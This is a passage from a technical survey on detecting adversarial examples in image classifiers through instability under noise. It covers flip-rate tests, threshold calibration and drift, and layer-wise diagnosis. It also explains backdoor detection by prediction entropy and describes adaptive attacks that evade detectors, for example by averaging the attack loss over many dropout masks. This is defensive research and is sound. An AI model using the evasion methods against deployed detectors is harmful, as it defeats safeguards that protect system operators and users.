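Flips on the first two runs give a ratio of 25, which is enough to flag the input. If there are no flips, the ratio falls below 1/19 on the 35th run, and the test clears the input. A single flip cancels the evidence of about 19 runs without one, so an input that flips once needs 55 runs to pass. On average, the test takes roughly 40 runs for an input with a true flip rate of 10% and 55 for one with a rate of 2%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 90. Inputs with a true rate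 near 5% take the longest, around 75 runs on average and sometimes far more, because the evidence doesn't drift toward either threshold. It makes sense to limit the number of runs and flag any input still undecided at the limit.

To meet Carlini and Wagner's 1% standard for false positives, the test may wrongly flag only 1% of inputs with a 2% flip rate. If it may still miss 5% of inputs with a 10% flip rate, the likelihood ratio must reach 95 before the test flags an input. That takes three flips in a row, instead of two under a 5% limit, and clearing an input that never flips takes 36 runs instead of 35.

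These error rates describe how well the test sorts inputs by flip rate. They don't limit the share of ordinary inputs it flags, since an ordinary input with a true flip rate of 10% will nearly always be flagged. This probably explains much of the 26% false-positive rate that Wang and colleagues' best-performing operator had on CIFAR-10, despite nominal error rates of 5%. For that operator, they set the threshold at about 6%, the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the average flip rate of ordinary images. A threshold so close to the average is bound to leave many ordinary images above it. Raising the threshold by a multiplier reduced false positives, but it also reduced detection and required more altered networks. A conformal threshold would have tied the flags directly to a chosen false-positive rate.

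Their two comparison rates were also close together, at about 5.4% and 6.6%, so each run provided little evidence. An image would need 15 flips in a row to be flagged, or 233 runs without a flip to pass.

### Rare attacks and the choice of target

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flags can be false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks. Out of a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 1% of the other 999,900 inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are attacks.

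In general, if π is the share of attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are attacks is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In this example, f would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the flags to be attacks. The conformal rule needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs to guarantee a rate that low. Very few scores can exceed the resulting threshold, so the detector would usually catch fewer attacks too. If one input in 100 were an attack, about half of the original detector's flags would already be correct.

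A flag still raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.94%, a factor of 94. Some false alarms will also reveal ordinary mistakes worth catching.

Often nobody knows how common attacks will be, so Yun and colleagues give a lower limit on accuracy that holds for any share of attacks. Let C be the share of ordinary inputs that the system classifies correctly and doesn't flag, and R the share of attacked inputs that it either flags or classifies correctly. If a share p of inputs are attacks, overall accuracy is (1 − p)C + pR, which is never less than C × R. They suggest choosing the false-positive target that gives the highest C × R.

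This bound is looser than necessary. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of C and R, so it is at least the smaller of the two, which is never less than their product. The difference can affect the choice of target, as the CIFAR-10 results for the fast gradient sign attack show.

| False-positive target | C | R | C × R | Smaller of C and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
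| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 82.3% | 84.6% |

The product is highest at a target of 10%, but the true worst case is best at 5%. If attacks make up at most 1% of inputs, the 1% target is best under both Yun and colleagues' tighter version of the bound and a direct calculation of the worst case.

Both bounds assume that C and R will be the same in use as in the test. C will stay the same only if ordinary inputs don't change, and R only if attackers do no better than the attack tested, which didn't take the detector into account. The bounds also count the harm of a false alarm on a correct answer as equal to that of a successful attack. Without the detector, the same network classified 92.5% of ordinary images and 25.8% of attacked ones correctly, so adding the detector at the 1% target improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than roughly 1.5%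 of inputs. Flagging rarer attacks is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more damage than a false alarm.

### One threshold or several

With a single threshold, the overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between classes. If there are ten equally common classes and all the false alarms are in one of them, an overall rate of 1% means the detector wrongly flags 10% of the inputs in that class.

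The engineer can instead calibrate a separate threshold for each class, grouping inputs by predicted class because the true class of a new input is unknown. The conformal argument then applies within each group, provided that future ordinary inputs with that prediction resemble the group's calibration inputs.

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more calibration data. Splitting 1,000 calibration inputs evenly over ten classes leaves 100 for each. For a 1% target, the rule then uses the highest of the 100 scores as the threshold, so one odd photograph can set it for the whole class. The resulting false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, as large as the target. ImageNet's thousand classes would need at least 99,000 calibration images. Grouping classes with similar flip rates is a reasonable compromise. Separate thresholds may also help an attacker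 who can choose which wrong class the network predicts, since the detector tolerates more instability in classes with high thresholds.

Wang and colleagues set their threshold from ordinary images because flip rates varied much more between different attacks. A threshold based on one known attack can miss others. In the mutation tests on CIFAR-10, the halfway point between the average flip rates for correctly classified images and for images from the JSMA attack was 26%. A threshold there would miss the average image from the black-box attack, which had a flip rate of 22%.

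The same problem affects detectors that learn from examples of attacks. Drenkow (2022) argues in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* that such training biases a detector towards the attacks it has seen, although future attacks may be of any kind. One older detector in Yun and colleagues' comparison had an AUROC of 0.91 against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 when its training included that attack, but only 0.63 when it didn't. Known attacks are still useful for choosing the noise level and number of runs, and for estimating the detection rate, as long as the final threshold comes from ordinary inputs.

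### Combining scores

Different scores can catch different attacks, but they come in different units. A flip rate of 0.10 and a mutual information of 0.10 have nothing in common. Quantile normalisation puts them on one scale by replacing each score with its percentile among ordinary inputs, then converting the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. The 50th percentile becomes 0, the 90th becomes 1.28 and the 97.5th becomes 1.96. Yun and colleagues square the two normalised scores in their detector and add them:

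combined score = s₁² + s₂²

An input at the 97.5th percentile on one score and the 50th on the other gets a combined score of 3.84. One at the 90th percentile on both gets 3.28, so this formula gives more weight to one extreme value than to two moderate ones. Ordinary inputs average about 2.

Squaring also removes the sign, so an unusually stable decision counts as much as an unusually unstable one. This may help catch an attack that pushes an image far past the boundary, which can produce fewer flips than normal. However, some of the permitted false alarms will then be ordinary decisions that are very stable. An engineer who only wants to flag instability should set negative values to zero before squaring.

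If the two scores were independent and exactly normal, a threshold of 9.21 on the combined score would flag 1% of ordinary inputs. Real scores are usually correlated, so it is safer to calibrate the threshold on the combined scores of inputs that were not used for normalisation. Running two separate detectors and flagging an input if either one does is simpler, but their false alarms can add up, so each detector's target has to be 0.5% to keep the total at 1%.

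### Drift and ordinary noise

The conformal guarantee fails when ordinary inputs change, such as when a camera gets dirty or users start sending a different kind of photograph. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on clean CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on altered but harmless ones.

| Change to ordinary images | False positives, old threshold | False positives, new threshold |
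|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Resetting the threshold on images with the same alteration corrected the false-positive rate in every case, without any change to the detector. A lower false-positive target may be harder to maintain. In a separate test with random noise that left every prediction unchanged, the strongest noise raised false positives from 5% to 17.5% at one threshold and from 1% to 12.4% at a higher one.

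The calibration set therefore needs to contain the variation expected in use. In another of Yun and colleagues' experiments, the detector flagged 66% of harmlessly cropped images when it was calibrated only on noisy ones. Calibrating on cropped, mirrored and noisy images together brought the false-flag rate for each type back to between 4% and 6%. But the detector then caught 88% of attacks, compared with 96% when calibrated on cropped images alone. Allowing for more harmless variation raises the threshold, so some attacks fall below it.

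An engineer can watch for drift by counting flags. At a 1% rate, 10,000 ordinary inputs a day should produce about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of 10, so a day with 150 needs an explanation. The count alone can't distinguish a dirty camera from a series of attacks. Automatic recalibration on recent inputs can't distinguish them either, which makes it dangerous. If ten of the latest 1,000 inputs are attacks with higher scores than all the others, the 991st smallest score, which becomes the new threshold, belongs to an attack. Nearly all ordinary inputs would then go unflagged, and so would every attack that scored no higher than the threshold.

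Recalibration also can't help if ordinary and attacked inputs have come to look alike. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) studied networks split between a small device and a server. The device computes the first layers and sends the activations over a wireless link to the server, which computes the rest. The attacker replaces the activations in transit. The detector is an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations, and it flags activations that it reconstructs badly or compresses to an unusual representation.

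On clean activations, the detector flagged 94.5% of the attacks and 0.4% of the ordinary inputs. With bursts of interference on the wireless link, it flagged 95.8% of the attacks but also 30.1% of the ordinary inputs. Similar interference reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points at three of the four noise levels that Yousefi and Debroy tried, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the rise in false positives.

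The overlap depended on the layer. In VGG19, with strong attacks and severe noise, the original detector's AUROC was 0.75 at layer 16, 0.66 at layer 18 and 0.31 at layer 20. Adding measures based on medians, which a few badly corrupted activations barely affect, raised the AUROC to at least 0.99 at layers 16 and 18, but only to 0.56 at layer 20. Deeper layers weren't always worse. In MobileNet under the most extreme noise, the improved detector reached 0.94 at layer 40 but only 0.62 at layer 20. This detector doesn't perturb anything, but a flip-rate test could have the same difficulty, because noise already in the activations may move ordinary inputs closer to a boundary before the test begins. Engineers should calibrate the threshold on activations that include the real noise and compare several layers under that noise.

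### What to do with a flagged decision

The system can respond to a flag by abstaining, which means giving no answer. This takes no extra computation, but it withholds correct answers too. In the CIFAR-10 results above, the 5% target reduced the share of ordinary images that the system classified correctly without a flag from 92.5% to 88.5%, so about four in every five false alarms were on correct answers. That may be acceptable in a photo album, where a picture can be left unlabelled, but a moving car still has to respond to the road, so it needs a safe fallback such as slowing down. Abstaining also shows an attacker that the input was flagged, so they can alter it and try again. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of a flag, they will need 20 attempts on average to avoid one, so it's worth limiting repeated submissions.

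Sending flagged inputs to a person preserves more answers but takes time. In the base-rate example, reviewing the 10,094 flags from a million inputs at one minute each would take 168 hours, or about 106 minutes for every attack found. The reviewer should label the input rather than judge whether somebody has tampered with it, because a person can often name the object correctly without noticing the attack.

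Review can still be worth the money when nearly all the flags are false alarms. If each review costs $1 and each successful attack would cost $200, the 10,094 reviews cost about $10,000 and prevent up to $19,000 of damage. At these prices, it pays to review any decision that has more than a 0.5% chance of being an attack. If the engineer can estimate these costs, they are a better basis for the threshold than a conventional 1%.

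Rerunning the test takes less effort than human review, but it only corrects sampling error. If ordinary inputs flip in 2% of runs and attacked ones in 10%, a first stage of 30 runs could send every input that flips at least twice to a second stage. This would send on 12% of ordinary inputs and 82% of attacked ones. If the second stage used 200 fresh runs and flagged inputs that flipped ten or more times, the two stages together would have a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and a detection rate of 81%. An ordinary input would take 54 runs on average. Thirty runs alone, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, would detect only 35% of attacked inputs.

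The second stage has to be more accurate than the first. Repeating the same 30-run test and clearing the input if it passes either time would reduce detection from 35% to 12%. If the network repeats a mistake in nearly every run, only a different model or a person can catch it, which means running a second network or waiting longer for the answer.

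## Finding out why a decision was flagged

A flag shows that a decision is unstable, but the right response depends on the reason. A rare photograph may only need a person to label it, while a tampered model needs replacing. The table lists the main possible reasons, with a first check for each. "Nearest training images" are those whose activations in the last hidden layer are most similar to the flagged image's.

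| Possible cause | Example | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual but valid input | A horse photographed from behind | Are the nearest training images few but correctly labelled? |
| Wrong labels in the training data | A batch of donkeys labelled "horse" | Do the nearest training images have conflicting labels? |
| Input unlike the training data | A receipt sent to an animal classifier | Are even the nearest training images far away? |
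| Attack | A photograph altered to change its label | Do harmless changes, such as a slight blur, change the label back? |
| Defect of the whole model | A backdoor | Do unrelated inputs show the same fault? |

These checks are only a start. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) blurred three versions of a space shuttle photograph: the original, a copy with random noise and a copy altered by an attack. The network mislabelled all three blurred images, so a label that changes under blur is weak evidence of an attack.

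*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) automates part of the sorting. Its method estimates how often the network misclassifies examples similar to the flagged input, giving the closest examples the most weight. It then puts the flagged input into one of three categories: unlike the training data, near a boundary between classes, or in a region where the network often misclassifies ordinary inputs. There is no separate category for attacks, so an image that an attack has moved just past a boundary would probably be grouped with ordinary borderline cases.

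### Rare images and wrong labels

Ren and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the first two causes. They compared escape noise with two existing measures of how typical a training image is. Escape noise is the noise level at which an image loses its original label in at least half the runs.

The memorisation score measures how much the network needs to have seen an image in training to label it correctly. For image *i*, with label y_i, it is

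mem(i) = P(a network trained with *i* predicts y_i) − P(a network trained without *i* predicts y_i)

The consistency score is the chance that a network trained on a random sample of the other images predicts the image's label. If 98 of 100 networks trained with a photograph label it correctly, but only 30 of 100 trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68 and its consistency score is about 0.30. The two scores add up to roughly 1 because networks nearly always fit their own training images.

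On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, images with high memorisation and low consistency lost their labels at much lower noise levels. Ren and colleagues call both correlations strong and plot them, but give no coefficients. Memorisation is roughly one minus consistency, so the two correlations are close to a single piece of evidence. Escape noise is more practical to compute because it needs only one trained network, while the other scores require many.

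Given this result, we should expect a stability test to flag many rare but genuine inputs. Suppose 500 of 10,000 ordinary photographs show animals in unusual poses. If the test flags 12% of these and 0.42% of the rest, it meets a target false-positive rate of 1% overall, but 60 of the 100 flagged photographs show unusual poses. Calibrating a threshold for each class won't fix this if every class contains some unusual poses.

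Wrong training labels can have the same effect. Ren and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an increasing share of random labels, and the average escape noise fell steadily. They found the same trend in two other combinations of network and dataset. A network that fits random labels has to give neighbouring images different classes, which breaks the space of activations into small regions that noise can easily push an activation out of. Noise on the input or the weights showed no consistent trend, so only activation noise seems to reveal this effect. But an average over all images doesn't show whether instability spreads from the mislabelled images to correctly labelled ones nearby.

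Low escape noise therefore doesn't show whether an image is rare or mislabelled. This matters because more photographs of horses from behind would help the network with the rare image, but more photographs with random labels would not. The quickest way to tell is probably to look at the labels of the nearest training images. Ren and colleagues report no test on adversarial examples, so their results don't show how the escape noise of an attacked image compares with that of a rare one.

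### Why a backdoored decision can pass the test

A backdoor is a defect of the whole model that a flip rate may not reveal. Suppose the toy network has a backdoor whose trigger raises the second activation from 1 to 8. The cat photograph's activations are then (2, 8), and the logits are 4 for cat, 10 for dog and 8 for horse. The distance to the nearest boundary rises from 0.71 to 2. With a noise level of 0.55, the correct "cat" decision flipped in about 10% of runs, but the backdoored "dog" decision flips in only about one run in 7,000.

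Ren and colleagues look for backdoors by using so much noise that the input no longer matters, then checking how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. They measure evenness with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every run gives the same class and 1 if all classes are equally common. With 100 classes, a model that predicts one class in 95% of runs and spreads the rest evenly has a normalised entropy of about 0.09.

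They tested five kinds of backdoor attack on three combinations of network and dataset. The backdoored models had an average normalised entropy near zero because most runs ended in the attacker's target class, while the clean models spread their predictions widely. The test requires no knowledge of the trigger, and the dominant class is a good guess at the attacker's target. Large random noise on the input also made predictions independent of the photograph, but those predictions did not concentrate on the target class.

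In a family of convolutional networks, predictions concentrated more strongly on the target class in deeper models than in shallow ones. This effect was weaker in DeiT, a vision transformer, where predictions began to concentrate on the target class but spread out again as the noise increased. A test at one high noise level could therefore miss a backdoored transformer, so it makes sense to record how predictions change across the whole range of noise levels.

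Adding noise only to an early layer gives concentrated predictions even in clean models, so low entropy there is not a sign of a backdoor. Ren and colleagues report averages, not a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They used the default settings of a public toolbox for all five attacks, and none of the attacks was designed to avoid this test.

### Perturbing one layer at a time

If the model as a whole looks sound, the engineer next looks for the layers where the flagged decision is sensitive to noise. They add noise to one layer at a time and measure the flip rate. They do the same for the calibration set for comparison, because some layers produce more flips for almost every input.

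The linear formula for the flip rate, Φ(−m / (σ|g|)), applies to each layer, with that layer's noise level σ and gradient g. The margin m is the same whichever layer receives the noise, so a small margin raises the flip rate in every layer. If the flip rate rises in only some layers, the network is amplifying noise from those layers more than usual.

The flip rates in this table are invented to show three patterns.

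| Layer with noise | Typical photo | Photo A | Photo B | Photo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 12% | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 15% | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% | 5% | 5% |

Photo A flips more often than the typical photo, whichever layer receives the noise. These are the rates the formula gives for a margin half the usual size, so there is no reason to single out a layer. Layer 4 has the highest rate, but this is also true for the typical photo.

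For photo B, noise in any of the first three layers often flips the decision, while noise in layer 4 has its usual effect. The flip rates fit a threefold increase in amplification between layers 3 and 4, so that step is the one to investigate.

The decision on photo C is sensitive only to noise added directly to layer 3. Noise added to layers 1 and 2 also reaches layer 3, but apparently not in the direction that changes the decision. Real changes to the photograph have to pass through layers 1 and 2 as well, so this sensitivity may have little practical importance.

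With 1,000 runs per layer, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for a flip rate of 1% and 1.3 points for a rate of 22%. This many runs is practical if only flagged inputs get the full test. But testing more layers makes false leads more likely. If the engineer tests 50 layers and investigates any with a flip rate above the 99th percentile of the calibration set, an ordinary input has up to a 39% chance of producing at least one false lead, assuming the layers vary independently.

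*Pre-PEFT Probing* (2026) applies the one-layer-at-a-time design to whole models that process images and text. It perturbs each layer of the part that handles images, measures how far benchmark scores fall, and selects the layers with the smallest falls for further training. One kind of perturbation, adding a linear layer, reduced every benchmark score to zero, so it could not be used to compare layers.

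### How a disturbance grows or fades

A small disturbance δ in one layer reaches a later layer as

J_k … J_2 J_1 δ

where each J is the matrix of derivatives for one of the steps in between. Suppose each step triples a disturbance in one direction and cuts it to a fifth in another. After two steps, the first disturbance is nine times its original size and the second is 4%. ReLU blocks small disturbances to units that are well below zero, and averaging over an image cancels much of the noise that differs from position to position.

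A profile records the size of the disturbance at each layer. One simple measure is the relative error, the length of the change in a layer's activations divided by their original length. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) ranks layers by vulnerability using this measure. In one of its networks, the second trainable layer had the highest relative error. *The Shape of Noise* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) develops such profiles for corrupted images. It finds that different network designs amplify and suppress disturbances in characteristic patterns, which a benchmark's average error rate hides. It also injects disturbances into intermediate layers and uses the profiles to choose where to stabilise the network.

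*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) reports two patterns in how typing errors and similar faults in the input text change the activations of five language models. In two models, the change started large but shrank by 21% to 60% by the last layer. In the other three, it started small and usually grew with depth. In the two models checked for this, the pattern across layers was nearly the same for three sets of test questions, so it mostly reflects the model rather than the particular input. A large change in one layer is therefore informative only if it is larger than usual for that layer of that model.

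A large change in activations may also leave the margin, and therefore the decision, unchanged. Labiosa and colleagues compared two models on further kinds of typing error. Llama-3's final-layer difference was about four to five times as large as Phi-3.5's, yet Llama-3 kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5.

### Telling an attack from noise by its profile

Tan and colleagues tried to use layer profiles to recognise attacks on a VGG-16 network. For each image, they made an attacked copy and a copy with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. At every layer, they computed a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction and compared it with the heat map for the original image.

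Attacks changed the heat maps more than noise did, and the changes were larger in deeper layers. The first convolution in the fifth block was especially sensitive, but to noise as well as attacks. The changes also varied irregularly with attack strength. For example, reducing an attack to a quarter of its original strength changed the heat maps more than doubling or quadrupling it.

They counted a layer as compromised if its heat map changed more than it did for the median noisy copy. By this definition, about half the noisy copies would count as compromised too. The rate for attacked images ranged from about 40% to 80% depending on the attack's strength, so at the lower end the definition did no better than chance.

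To test a new image without a clean original, Tan and colleagues removed its fine noise and made at least 50 copies with fresh random noise of the same size. They then checked whether the image deviated more than these copies in the most sensitive layer. According to the abstract, such deviations can detect attacks, but the paper lists among its findings that the resulting thresholds are unreliable. The thresholds caught fewer attacks than NoiseCAM, the paper's proposed alternative, but also raised fewer false alarms.

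NoiseCAM combines two kinds of heat map from the network's third convolution layer to expose scattered patterns that don't belong to the main object. The most sensitive layer did not give the better detector. All these results come from one network and one attack tool, which found adversarial examples for only 48% of the 5,000 images.

Yun and colleagues later looked for a more specific pattern, hypothesizing that attacks often make the change in activations grow sharply over a few consecutive layers. Their detector combines a score for inconsistency between layers with a score for how unstable the output is when the image is altered.

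### When a layer counts as the cause

If a layer causes a flipped decision, changing that layer's activations should change the outcome. Researchers test this with activation patching. They run the network on a disturbed input, replace some of its activations with those from a run on the clean input, and see whether the original answer returns.

In a classifier that is a simple chain of layers, replacing all the activations in any one layer always restores the original answer, because the later layers receive no other input. This version of the test therefore can't single out a layer. The engineer has to replace something smaller, such as a group of units, one area of the image or the contribution of a single residual block.

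Labiosa and colleagues compared patching with other ways of choosing a layer. In Phi-3.5, which has 32 layers, restoring the clean state of a single layer worked best in layers 1 to 8, but the activations of failed and surviving inputs differed most in layers 28 to 32. In the two models where patching was reliable enough for this comparison, restoration tended to help least in the layers whose activations had changed most, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Because neighbouring layers behave so similarly, each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent points, and its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

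The best layer to restore was also a poor place for a repair. Small add-on modules trained to correct the errors generally made accuracy worse when placed in the early and middle layers. In Llama-3, adding them to layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, while adding them at the deepest position raised it by 1.1. Patching supplies the exact clean activations for one input, but a trained module changes the activations for every input, including those the network already handled correctly.

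Two controls from this work are also useful for image classifiers. Replacing the activations in every layer with clean ones should restore nearly all the original answers. If it doesn't, the patching procedure is faulty or incomplete. Labiosa and colleagues required at least 80%, and three of their five main models fell short. Replacing activations with random values should restore very few answers. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, random values restored 20.5%, compared with about 73% for clean activations in the first third of the layers. Not all of that 73% can therefore count as evidence about those layers.

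A flagged photograph usually has no clean version to copy from. The engineer can use typical photographs of the same predicted class instead, but should try several, because the result may depend on the choice. Suppose the engineer suspects that 20 filters in layer 3 cause photo B's instability. There would be good evidence for this if replacing their activations with typical values cut the flip rate from 22% to 2%, while doing the same to 20 random filters left it near 22%. The evidence would be stronger if copying the suspect activations into a stable photograph made it unstable, and if the same filters had this effect in other flagged photographs.

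Even then, the filters may only pass on a problem from earlier in the network. It is hard to tell whether a layer is at fault when later layers might be able to correct its errors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier method by Bhagoji and colleagues, which measures how far two inputs must move before a network's first few layers give both the same activations. If those layers never give two different inputs exactly the same activations, the method rates them as perfectly robust, even if they give images of a cat and a dog nearly identical activations, because later layers could in principle still tell the two apart.

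The cause may also be a route through several layers. Researchers call such a route a circuit if its components alone can reproduce the network's behaviour on the inputs in question. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two circuits for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird and an attacked copy of it. One was found by checking a sample of inputs, while the other is proven to hold for every input within a set range. Both use the same three filters in the first layer, but the proven circuit includes a fourth. The paper suggests that the fourth filter may help stabilise the signal where the attack altered the picture.

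## Do unstable decisions reveal adversarial vulnerability?

Checking for instability exposes many adversarial examples, but far fewer if the attacker knows about the check. Instability is also a poor predictor of how well a whole model would withstand attack.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, including Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. Their attack looks for an altered image x' that minimises

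|x' − x|² + c · ℓ(x')

ℓ(x') = max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

Here x is the original image, Z_t is the logit of the class that the attacker wants, Z_other is the highest logit among the remaining classes, and c balances the two terms. The second term falls as Z_t rises relative to Z_other, until Z_t leads by κ. After that, only a smaller change to the image improves the result. With κ = 0, the altered image therefore ends up barely inside the wrong class.

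The decision on an image in that position flips easily. In the earlier layer of 4,096 units, a decision with a margin of 2 flipped in 0.6% of runs. If an attack leaves the wrong class with a margin of 0.1, the decision flips in 45% of runs. But if the attacker sets κ to 2, the attacked image has the same margin as the ordinary one, and its decision flips equally often if the margin's gradient has the same length.

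The dropout detector caught 75% of images from this attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The second figure is harder to judge because Carlini and Wagner give no false-positive rate for CIFAR-10, but it was still a good result by the study's standards. Another detector, a second network that took the hidden activations as input, caught 99% of images from two weaker attacks but only 81% from this one, while also flagging 28% of ordinary images. Feinman and colleagues' kernel density measure failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of attacked images had a higher density than their originals.

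A simple blur gave similar evidence that these images sit close to a boundary. It corrected the labels of 80% of the attacked images that were only just inside the wrong class. An attack that did not account for the blur had to change the image about three times as much for the wrong label to remain after blurring.

Some detectors measure closeness to the boundary directly by attacking the input again. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, describe one detector that counts the steps a second attack needs to change the label and another that measures the size of the change. Few steps or a small change suggest that somebody has already attacked the input. In their own method, they assume that a detector has flagged the input, continue the second attack until the label changes, and take the new label as the correct one. They expect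 more difficulty with black-box attacks, which work without the network's gradients and can leave an image further from the boundary. This fits the mutation tests on CIFAR-10, where the black-box attack produced the fewest label changes of the five attacks.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a simple noise test for detecting attacks in radiology. The test adds Gaussian noise to a medical image eight times and flags the image if the median change in the prediction is too large. Across three networks, three kinds of scan and four attacks, it caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of ordinary ones. The attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which suits this kind of test best. The experiment also left out images that the network had misclassified without an attack,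 so it doesn't show whether the test can distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes.

### Attacks that target the detector

An attacker who knows about the dropout detector has to make the network choose the wrong class and keep the variance score U below the threshold τ. In their first attempt, Carlini and Wagner combined these goals by adding an extra class called "adversarial", with the logit

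(1 + U − τ) · max Z

The enlarged network outputs the extra class if U is above τ and the largest ordinary logit is positive, and one of the ordinary classes otherwise. They then ran their usual attack on this network. The same approach had defeated another detector in the study, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples.

The detector withstood the attack because the formula for U was hard to optimise. U depends on softmax probabilities, which change quickly near a tie but hardly at all when one class is far ahead. With two classes and equal logits, a small change in the logit gap changes the probability by a quarter as much. With a gap of 10, the effect is about 5,500 times smaller. The gradient of U therefore varies too much for any single value of c to balance U against the size of the change to the image.

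The successful attack didn't use U at all. Carlini and Wagner drew K dropout masks, which gave them K fixed networks, and minimised the sum of the attack's ordinary loss over all of them:

ℓ_1(x') + ℓ_2(x') + … + ℓ_K(x')

If the wrong class wins under enough masks, it will probably win under new ones too. The passes then agree, and U is close to zero. This attack evaded the detector in 98% of attempts.

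A wrong decision is more stable under dropout when its lead is spread over many units. Suppose that in a linear model the wrong class leads by 4, and that four units contribute 1 each. With a dropout rate of 0.5, all four are off in one pass out of 16, and the lead disappears. If 400 units contribute 0.01 each, the lead is still 4 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.2, so the label almost never flips. An optimiser that works against many dropout masks at once favours a lead spread over many units, a larger lead, or both.

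The attacked images had to be very stable to score below the threshold, because one complete change of class in 30 passes is enough to push the score above it. If every attacked image had the same flip rate and every flip were complete, a 98% success rate would require a flip rate of about 0.07% per pass.

This stability required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average L2 size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which Carlini and Wagner describe as close to what a person can notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change was still invisible. If spread evenly, the CIFAR-10 change would shift each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values by about 5 steps on a scale of 255, and the MNIST change would shift each of a digit's 784 pixels by about 33 steps.

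Carlini and Wagner concluded that dropout was the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". An attacker who knew about the detector that read hidden activations needed a change only 34% larger than the one needed to fool the classifier alone. The paper describes dropout's figure of 3.68 as the largest change that any of the defences required on MNIST, although it gives 3.81 for kernel density. But kernel density gave no protection on CIFAR-10, so dropout had the stronger overall record.

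The aware attack also worked against networks that the attacker couldn't inspect. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different parts of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with a change of 4.23. They saw this as partly a success for the defence, because randomness had made attacking a fully known network almost as hard as attacking an unseen one. In 2017 they considered randomisation the most promising direction for research.

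### The log-odds test and the replies to it

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds Are Odd*, developed a noise test that doesn't need the label to flip. It adds random noise to the input and measures how the gap between two logits changes. For the predicted class y and each other class z, the measure is the average over the noise η of

[Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η)] − [Z_z(x) − Z_y(x)]

The test compares this change with its mean and spread for ordinary images with the same pair of classes, and flags the input if the change is too large for at least one z. For example, if an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat to make the network predict "dog", noise tends to raise the cat logit relative to the dog logit. This change is larger than for a real photograph of a dog, and its direction also suggests the original class. Roth and colleagues reported a detection rate of about 99% on CIFAR-10,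 with 1% false positives.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) replied in *Are Odds Really Odd?* with an attack that makes an altered image's logits resemble those of ordinary images. The wrong class then leads each competitor by a normal-looking margin, so it probably looks normal under noise too. The detection rate fell below 2.2%, even with 5% false positives. An attack on a new detector trained on these altered images could evade it too.

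In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, including the log-odds test. The defences' developers had already tried to test them against attackers who knew about the defence.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their radiology detector because it would be unlikely to survive the noise, but they don't try one. An attacker could average the loss over many noisy copies of an image, just as Carlini and Wagner averaged it over dropout masks. The radiology detector's 94.8% detection rate therefore applies only to attackers who don't take the detector into account.

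### Looking for jumps between layers

Yun and colleagues assume that an attack makes activation changes grow sharply at a few layers, and they look for that growth. A detector can't measure this growth directly because it doesn't have the original image, so they use two indirect scores.

Recovery testing works backwards from the last hidden layer. For each earlier layer k, a small network R_k learns to reconstruct that layer's activations from the last layer's. It trains only on ordinary images. For a new image, the reconstruction error is

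e_k = |z_k − R_k(z_L)|²

where z_k and z_L are the activations in layer k and the last hidden layer. Suppose that an attacked cat still looks like a cat in layer k but like a dog in the last layer. R_k will then reconstruct something suited to a dog, and the error will be large.

The score also depends on how unevenly the errors are spread over the layers:

(log n − H) · log(average error)

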